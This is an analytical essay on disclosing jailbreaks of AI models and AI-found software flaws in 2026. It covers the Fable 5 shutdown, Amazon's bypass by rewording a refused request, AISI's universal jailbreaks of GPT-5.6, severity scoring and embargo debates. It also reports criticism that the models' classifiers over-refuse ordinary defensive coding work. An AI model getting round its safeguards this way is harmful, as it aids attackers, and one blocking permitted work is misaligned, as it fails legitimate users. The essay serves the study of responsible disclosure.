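Even with a broader definition, a researcher still has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and Appel (2025) called for a shared system in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, and the FLARE-AI team has since built one. The team first compared 12 existing channels, run by developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had seven to 53 fields and asked for different information, so a researcher could not send the same report everywhere. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

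FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system rejects the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter must fill in at least six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system uses the answers to suggest which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The reporter makes the final choice, or downloads the report and sends it privately.

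CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports. Carnegie Mellon University explains that reports enter VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC staff and the university's AI security team review each report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers. They can also publish a notice and assign the flaw a CVE number, an identifier that lets different organisations refer to the same flaw. A jailbreaker would then have a coordinator that doesn't work for the company with the flaw, which the developers' own bounties don't offer.

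When the FLARE-AI team released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. It cannot release a researcher from an NDA or make a developer reply. Sending a universal jailbreak to many organisations at once also creates more chances for a leak, as the Meltdown embargo showed. FLARE-AI does not keep its own copies of reports, so it has no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

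MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests for comparing AI systems, argued in a June 2026 post that "the patch model is breaking" and that AI evaluation needs a new way to disclose findings. The post is cited in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Testers face a somewhat different problem from someone who has found one jailbreak. If 20% of the attacks in a test succeed against a model, the developer can't fix that percentage as it would fix a line of code. But the testers can publish the percentage to help buyers choose between models, and show the attacks only to the developer.

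### Sharing among developers

Developers can also pass reports to each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to share significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to one member, that company could use the agreement to alert the others, even if an NDA prevents the researcher from doing so. The companies could also exchange examples of attacks to train their classifiers.

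This might be the quickest way to deal with a jailbreak that works on several models, because each company already has people who know how to use the information. But it depends on companies helping their competitors, and outsiders can't see how often they do. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared the reports they received, even when rivals' models might have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on how much they use the agreement. Without such figures, a researcher who has told one company can't assume that the others know.

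### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's more ambitious proposal is an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports all year. It would check who the submitters were and hold them to a limited NDA. Outside specialists would help it judge whether the model's answers were really dangerous, based on a standard that all the leading developers had helped write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

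The developers would have a fixed period to respond, during which everyone would keep the jailbreak confidential. The clearing house would then help the researcher publish the work with credit and pay them a bounty from the developers' contributions. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

This would remove several problems with the existing bounties. A developer could no longer grade its own failures or keep a finding secret indefinitely, and a researcher would not have to choose between being paid and warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have some personal interest in such a system, since both find jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. They also know from this work how uneven the present arrangements are.

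The clearing house would probably hold working jailbreaks and samples of the dangerous answers they produce, which would make it a target for thieves and spies. If it vetted submitters too strictly, it would exclude some of the people the bounties exclude now. It would also depend on funding from the companies it graded. CERT/CC's long record shows that an outside coordinator can work with competing vendors, but CERT/CC can usually tell the public to install a patch. The clearing house might have no fix to recommend, so it would have to decide what a researcher may present when the embargo ends and the jailbreak still works.

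## June to December 2026: a jailbreak report takes a model offline

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government responded to a jailbreak by cutting off foreigners' access to the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called this the government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Researchers at Amazon had described the jailbreak in a private report, and nobody had presented it at a conference.

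### The launch and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, alongside Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public, so only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the same hacking abilities. Its classifiers passed sensitive requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

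The safeguards were almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had still warned at launch that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow in scope or expensive to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could study any that succeeded.

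Pliny soon announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals and had not disabled the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

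Outsiders could check whether the answers were already public, but only Anthropic could easily check which model had written them. Not everyone accepted Anthropic's account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote flatly that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

The disagreement was partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Three weeks later it used a broader definition that included "minor" jailbreaks, and it classed all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. The broader definition is better, because a developer that trains a model to refuse a request presumably wants the refusal to hold. But Pliny's screenshots did not show that he had reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

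### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. The order barred access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening.

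Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled models for such findings, developers could hardly release new ones.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's fullest on-the-record account. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. Sacks denied any connection to an earlier dispute over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and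 that it doesn't share the details.

Much of the press coverage of those two days relied on anonymous sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Nolan reported most of the anonymous claims, and Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, added some background.

| Claim | Who made it | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on 11 June | Several media reports | Amazon would not discuss it |
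| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source | Kahn found Amazon's reason for testing unclear |
| At least five other companies also called officials | Axios, without naming them | Nothing on the record |
| A group linked to China had already used the technique | Unnamed sources | Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it |
| Anthropic got 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat | A source at Anthropic | Unnamed officials said they had spent hours asking it to cooperate |
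| Anthropic angered the administration by asking Katie Moussouris to review the report | One unnamed source | Nothing on the record |

The two sides' accounts of the Friday talks conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's representatives argued that the finding was minor and that other models could do the same. Officials who believed they faced a national security threat could reasonably have taken that as a refusal. One unnamed source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

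Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, which is important for judging Amazon's conduct. Unless Amazon had tested Fable 5 before its release, Anthropic had at most three days to respond, compared with the 45 days CERT/CC gives software vendors. Amazon was also an unusual finder because it sells access to Anthropic's models and is a major investor in the company.

Pliny's public claim may also have contributed. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that officials were alarmed by Amazon's work and by another researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model. The article did not name the researcher.

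Much of the harm from the shutdown fell on customers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Anthropic's customers lost the model overnight because of a report they had not seen, whereas people who own a router can keep using it after the vendor withdraws it from sale.

### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Moussouris described Amazon's experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her firm, Luta Security. Anthropic had privately given her the report on the experiment and asked for her opinion. The researchers had asked three models to look for security issues in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked for fixes instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts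 for testing the patches.

Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought helping with this work was the most valuable thing a model could do for security. She also argued that Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only minor, known flaws. Its account of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers blocked as a precaution.

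The demonstration code probably mattered most to the government. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House appeared alarmed by Fable 5's ability to create a proof of concept. Defenders need such code too, because a script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack. An attacker can use the same script as a starting point. In 2001, Schneier defended publishing demonstration code partly because outsiders needed it to check vendors' patches.

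Amazon's finding was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though a minor one. Fable 5 refused a request, and the researchers got much the same help by rewording it. Anthropic also says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and at least one answer came close to that. Moussouris makes a good case that the safeguard was too strict, but the researchers still got around it.

Moussouris's review is the best independent account of the report, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She had also spent years fighting export controls on security work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they covered vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. Moussouris helped negotiate exemptions, and the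 experience made her alert to the danger that rules meant for attackers can also stop defenders from sharing what they know.

Stamos organised an open letter against the controls. According to SC Media, the signatories addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the kind of code review that Amazon had described. Most of them can't have read Amazon's report, so although the letter is strong evidence of what other models could do, it is weak evidence of what Amazon had found.

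Stamos also said that only the restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug in it.

An administration official told Axios that the government was not worried about other companies' models because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. This suggests a more reasonable concern than the one the signatories answered. Fable 5 had Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, so even if an easy bypass produced harmless results at first, officials could regard it as a warning that other people might get much further.

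Anthropic replied that its safeguards did not fail all at once, and that their wide safety margin meant a prompt could get past the outer edge of the classifiers and still be far from anything dangerous. It also said that outside testers, its own staff and two governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The public evidence favoured Anthropic, because nobody had shown Fable 5 helping an attacker do something that weaker models couldn't. A temporary restriction could still have been sensible while officials checked this, but it is hard to justify an immediate order against every foreign user on the public evidence.

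Some supporters of tighter AI control also objected to how the government had acted. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be right but needed clear rules and consistent standards, and he called on Congress to write them. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

### The return, and its price

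On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

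Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are what defenders do all day. She had predicted that any fix would harm defence, and Anthropic's account largely supports her, although neither side said how many more requests the classifier blocked.

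The classifiers could also hinder people who study jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when its author used Fable 5 to look for recent research on the subject, the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic opened its public reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks at the same time and promised to notify the government quickly of significant ones. Someone who reports a significant jailbreak to Anthropic should therefore expect officials to hear about it. Software researchers have usually been able to assume that a vendor would use their report to fix the product, but a jailbreaker now has to consider that the report might also lead a government to restrict the model.

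### A scale for severity

The affair also led Anthropic to propose its draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale is modeled on CVSS, which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The draft's four axes work as follows.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Public tools or other models can do the same | The results match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
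| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many tasks or types of vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

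The first and third axes measure different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak might produce work that would impress a professional hacker but take great skill with language models to repeat. Such a jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

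Anthropic may raise the result but not lower it. It might raise the result if a narrow and unreliable jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in software that millions of people use, or if someone could combine the technique with another jailbreak.

A severity rating needs a date because it can change over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, behaviour that would have been severe in December 2021 scores zero today. A rating can also fall during an embargo. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in January and agrees to stay silent until April. If another company releases a model in March that gives the same help without a jailbreak, the jailbreak may count as CJS-0 when the researcher presents it. The lower score is sensible for deciding how much detail is safe to publish, but it would be unfair to judge the developer's January response by it.

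### Who does the grading

By Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, the jailbreak added no capability and would rate CJS-0, so the scale formalises the argument Anthropic had made to the White House. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a good way to estimate how much it adds to attackers' abilities, but the baseline then depends partly on what other developers allow. If several companies released models with the same dangerous weakness, a jailbreak that exposed it in one of them might score zero, even though attackers would have more help than before.

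It also barely covers what an easy bypass shows about the safeguard itself, which may have been the government's main worry. Anthropic could raise the score for this at its discretion, but the draft doesn't require it to.

Resilient Cyber objected that companies would own the scale used to judge their own models, and so would face the same doubts about credibility as software vendors that grade their own flaws. The rule against lowering a level helps only after the scores have been assigned. The developer still judges the capability gain, and a score of zero for it ends the process. Outsiders could check that judgement fairly easily by trying the same task on other public models, but they would need to see the report. In Amazon's case, Moussouris is the only outsider known to have seen it.

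Another objection was that the scale does not account for how companies use the model. It gives the same score to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot, which may embarrass its owner, and to the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems, which could do serious damage. Resilient Cyber expected that most organisations would not adjust the scores for their own use, since few had done so with CVSS. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores, because they do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

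Resilient Cyber called for an independent body to run the scale and suggested OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that scoring project, so the suggestion was not neutral. He wrote before Anthropic published the full draft, but his point about independence still applies to it. Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft in late November 2026.

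### A worse finding, a calmer response

Within weeks, a more serious finding about another company's model drew a much milder reaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. It disclosed in its safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and they did not seem to make the model less capable.

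AISI had help that a real attacker would lack. It could read the reasoning of the system that monitored the model, it knew the exact wording of the policy, and it could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks and worked to block them before the launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI's automated search makes this prediction more convincing. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of tasks in a test of hacking ability, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks in every round. They had also found one in GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous model, in six hours. According to The Decoder, AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final fixes to GPT-5.5 worked,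 because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The US government had already restricted GPT-5.6, but for a different reason and with OpenAI's cooperation. From 26 June, only a small group of approved partners could use a preview, which OpenAI said it had limited at the government's request. Officials cleared a wider release on 8 July, and the next day OpenAI launched the model and published AISI's finding. *Policy Pulse* called the finding arguably worse than Amazon's because the jailbreaks AISI found were universal and gave access to autonomous exploit development.

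Several differences might explain the gentler treatment. AISI had reported the jailbreaks privately during testing, and OpenAI had time to respond before the public could use the model. OpenAI had also agreed to a slow release, whereas Sacks accused Amodei of refusing to act. Officials may also have thought GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than Mythos. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. These are fair reasons to treat the two cases differently, but developers and researchers could not have learned from any public rule that they would count.

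An executive order of 2 June was supposed to make the process more regular. It gave officials until 1 August to set up tests to identify models good enough at hacking to need special government attention. But the tests are classified, so an independent researcher may not know whether a model is close to the threshold.

The system card is a useful example of announcing a jailbreak without showing it. Readers learned who had done the testing, what special access they had, roughly how long they took and what the jailbreaks made possible, but not how the jailbreaks worked. OpenAI also included AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow, which a company would not choose to advertise. The announcement was much more informative than Pliny's screenshots for anyone deciding how far to trust the safeguards, and it gave attackers far less information than a working prompt would.

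### Pliny holds one back

In July Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak because he feared that publishing it would lead to bans on models. This was a change for someone who had long posted jailbreaks at launch to show how weak the guardrails were. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a successful demonstration might convince officials that the guardrails were weak, and they might respond by taking the model offline for everyone.

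Researchers in older disputes had little reason to worry about this. Lynn risked a lawsuit when he showed how to attack Cisco's routers, but he did not have to fear that the government would switch the routers off. A single order to the developer can take a hosted model offline within hours. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, worried that the order against Anthropic would make AI companies less open with the government. Pliny's decision suggests that the order could make independent researchers more secretive too.

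Secrecy had an obvious benefit here, since a public universal jailbreak could have helped many attackers at once. But keeping a jailbreak from the public doesn't fix the model. The developer needs a report to do that, and other people may find the same technique in the meantime. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that skilled testers with good access might need only hours.

Withholding the method does not necessarily prevent a ban either. The government acted against Fable 5 after seeing a private report, and the technique became public only later, when Anthropic and Moussouris described it to argue that it was harmless.

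## 2026: software embargoes under pressure from AI-found flaws

In 2026, some software maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) decided that many embargoes were pointless because AI tools had made it very likely that others would find the same flaws. That August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommended limited embargoes for jailbreaks, asking AI developers to copy a practice that software projects were already reconsidering.

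### The debate on oss-security

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the argument on 28 April on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he wrote that researchers using language models were flooding his projects with reports. He was tempted to assume that any flaw found this way was "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop keeping such reports secret. He also worried that AI services train on what users type, so a maintainer who asked a chatbot for help with a secret flaw might enable a later user to find it.

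The worry about training is the weaker one. Dahlman (2026) replied that the related private lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model. Stanley's colleagues estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model.

There was better evidence that people were finding the same flaws independently. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that several groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. In May Bagnall (2026) added that Samba, a file-sharing project, was receiving duplicate reports for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

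Other replies questioned whether this applied to every AI-found flaw. Dahlman distinguished a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer from one that costs a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find. Holt (2026), who works on the free operating system MidnightBSD, said people scan popular projects far more than small ones. Even if a model could find a flaw, people may not be looking for it.

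Both sides appealed to maintainers' limited time. Holt asked readers to imagine running a small project as a hobby and learning of a public flaw in the middle of a working day. He wanted a few days to test a fix, not 90, and thought anyone who published immediately should at least supply a patch. Dahlman argued that AI was speeding up discovery more than repair, and that ending embargoes would only add interruptions. Stanley replied in a follow-up that secrecy also takes time, that his overloaded teams were breaking embargoes by accident, and that a public report let the wider community help. His argument is good for a project with many contributors but weak for a hobby project like the one Holt described.

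Stanley settled on a modest change, which was to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using public AI services on secret flaws. Even this drew a complaint in May, when a reporter writing as ROI AI (2026) objected that OpenStack had made a serious report public and said they wouldn't have sent it had they known. The reporter had sent in about a dozen issues, and Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate.

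### Copy Fail

The day after Stanley's first message, the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux systems. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026), Theori said its AI tool had found the flaw in about an hour of scanning.

Theori reported the CopyFail flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March, and developers committed a fix on 1 April (UCLA, 2026). Most people install the kernel, the core of Linux, through a distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, which prepares its own version. *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026) explains that distributions did not have their patches ready when Theori published on 29 April. UCLA noted reports of attacks the next day.

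Each group had followed its own rules. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Theori's Brian Pak as saying that the company had given the kernel team a working exploit and had since learned that such details don't automatically reach the distributions. Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied in the same discussion that the job of the security team, which makes no announcements to anyone, ends when a fix enters the main code.

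He had also pointed out that the kernel team had published a severity score for the flaw. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, found that the team had scored 168 flaws that day. The scores ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so Copy Fail's 7.8 did not stand out. He asked the team to warn distributions directly, about a week ahead, of the few flaws that it knew would attract attention. He accepted that the rules made this hard for researchers too. In March the security firm Qualys had said it would stop contacting the distributions' private list about kernel flaws, because the list's policies differed so much from the kernel team's.

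Copy Fail is poor evidence that embargoes are useless. Theori kept the flaw quiet for 37 days, but the people who had to deliver the fix to users didn't know about the flaw, so they couldn't use that time. The attacks came so soon after publication that they probably resulted from it, and a week's warning would have helped.

A related flaw, Dirty Frag, became public on 7 May, five days before its embargo was due to end. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had told a closed group why the flaw mattered, while part of the fix was already visible in the kernel's public code. An outsider worked out the attack from that fix and published an exploit called Copy Fail 2. A public patch had also given away Kaminsky's DNS flaw. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Copy Fail 2 was not an AI discovery.

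### The kernel's rule

On 6 May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule treating any security bug found by AI as public, unless finding it takes special hardware or a government's resources. Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing the number of duplicate reports. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that someone still has to look for a bug, and that announcing it draws attention to something few people knew about. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary.

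The Linux kernel project adopted the rule the same month, in guidance by the developer Willy Tarreau, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The project's *Security bugs* tells people who used AI to find a bug that they "must treat it as public", because several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. They should mention that they have code that triggers the bug, but not publish it. For other bugs, the kernel's security team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

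The rule allows people to announce a flaw but not to show how to exploit it. This is a sensible compromise, but it protects users less than it once would have. Bagnall pointed out that language models also make it easier to write an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and he saw this as a reason to coordinate fixes.

Coopersmith (2026) listed the developers of three DNS servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, among those who seemed to share Stanley's view.

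### How much shorter should an embargo be?

In the older studies' formula for rediscovery, P = 1 − exp(−*rT*), much depends on the rate *r*. If AI tools raised the chance of rediscovery within 90 days to 50%, *r* would be ln 2 / 90, or about 0.0077 a day. That is nearly 13 times the rate implied by a 20% chance within a year, the higher of the 2017 estimates.

| Length of embargo | Risk at 20% a year | Risk at 50% in 90 days |
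|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4% | 5% |
| 14 days | 0.9% | 10% |
| 30 days | 1.8% | 21% |
| 45 days | 2.7% | 29% |
| 90 days | 5.4% | 50% |

An embargo of about seven days now carries the same risk that a 90-day embargo used to carry. Samba's figure gives about 12 days, if it means that a third of flaws have a second finder within 90 days. That estimate is rough because Bagnall did not say how far apart the duplicate reports were.

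Holding the risk constant ignores the harm of publishing before fixes are ready. To include it, suppose that suppliers finish their fixes at a rate *m*, so that a share exp(−*mT*) of users still have none when the embargo ends. Let *A* be the harm if everyone learns of the flaw before any fix exists, and *B* the harm if someone else finds it during the embargo. The expected harm is

H = *A* exp(−*mT*) + *B*(1 − exp(−*rT*)).

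When *Am* is greater than *Br* and *m* is greater than *r*, this is lowest at

*T* = ln(*Am*/*Br*) / (*m* − *r*).

If *A* and *B* are equal and a fix takes 30 days on average, the best embargo length falls from about 122 days at the old rate to 57 at the new one. If publication would do five times as much harm as rediscovery, the best length falls only from 171 days to 120. If *A* and *B* are equal but suppliers also use AI to cut the average fix time to ten days, the best length is about 28 days.

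Faster discovery therefore justifies shorter embargoes, but how much shorter depends on how quickly people can deliver fixes. If duplicate reports often arrive on the same day, as the kernel developers say, a short embargo removes less of the risk than the table suggests.

### When AI developers are the finders

AI developers now report large numbers of flaws in other people's software and have to decide how long to give maintainers to fix them before making them public. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces its 90-day deadline with 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally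 wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

The shorter deadlines are consistent with Project Zero's plan to reach 30 days by 2028, but many maintainers may struggle to meet them. By late August 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 421 of them, according to *Policy Pulse*. Some of those reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, the gap supports Dahlman's argument that flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic says that a person reviews its findings, and that it will suggest fixes where it can and agree on a manageable pace with each project.

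Anthropic is stricter with other companies than with itself. After its disclosure deadline passes, it can publish a flaw even if the vendor never responded, but its bounty terms set no date after which outsiders can publish the flaws they report to Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline for disclosure. Under the policy, OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. It may publish without consent in several situations, such as when attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy. The lack of a deadline suits an overworked maintainer who needs more time, but nobody can tell in advance how long OpenAI will wait.

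### Thirty exploits without notice

Some people abandoned coordinated disclosure. On 27 June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher called bikini began publishing "Exploitarium", a collection that grew to more than 30 exploits for flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, PHP and the VLC media player. The researcher claimed to have automated the search for flaws with OpenAI's models. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), the researcher said they had not warned any of the maintainers.

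Bikini's reason was education. They thought working exploits for current software would attract people to the field, and that write-ups of old flaws were less interesting and forced learners to install outdated programs. Working examples do help learners, but they could practise on old versions with a little extra effort, and publishing exploits for current software puts its users at risk. Security analyst Ethan Andrews told Poireault that attackers were already exploiting the worst of the flaws, which was in the networking library libssh2.

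Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the libssh2 flaw through formal channels. This is the kind of duplication Stanley described, but it doesn't justify the release, because Madani's report could lead to a fix without giving attackers a ready-made exploit.

### Six hours early

The most disputed embargo breach of the year concerned PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites. The security firm Calif found a way for attackers to run their own code on PHP servers without logging in. Close to 100 vendors agreed to wait for a joint release of the fixes, which the organisers moved forward a day after news leaked. The software supplier Chainguard published versions containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time.

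*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises three reasons given by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc: the flaw had been easy to find, much was already public, and other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Chainguard had found the flaw with an AI model and a basic prompt on the same night that one of the original researchers said something was coming in PHP. Lorenc noted that anyone could use the early versions, not just Chainguard's customers.

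Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that there were no confirmed exploits, only people probing and trying. He also said Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the disclosure group immediately.

News reports support part of each account. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reported that several other companies had also seen attempts. But attempts can fail, and the Foundation said it knew of no working exploit when it released the fixes. Barnes argued that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, since someone is always probing.

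Lorenc's reasons better justified an earlier release for everyone than Chainguard releasing first. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026) that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before. Chainguard's early versions protected the people who installed them, but attackers could also study them while most users were still waiting for a fix.

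Chainguard made its discovery with striking ease, though the tip had told it where to look. Long secrecy had not served PHP's users well either. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation said it had found one of the flaws in 2024 but had stalled for months.

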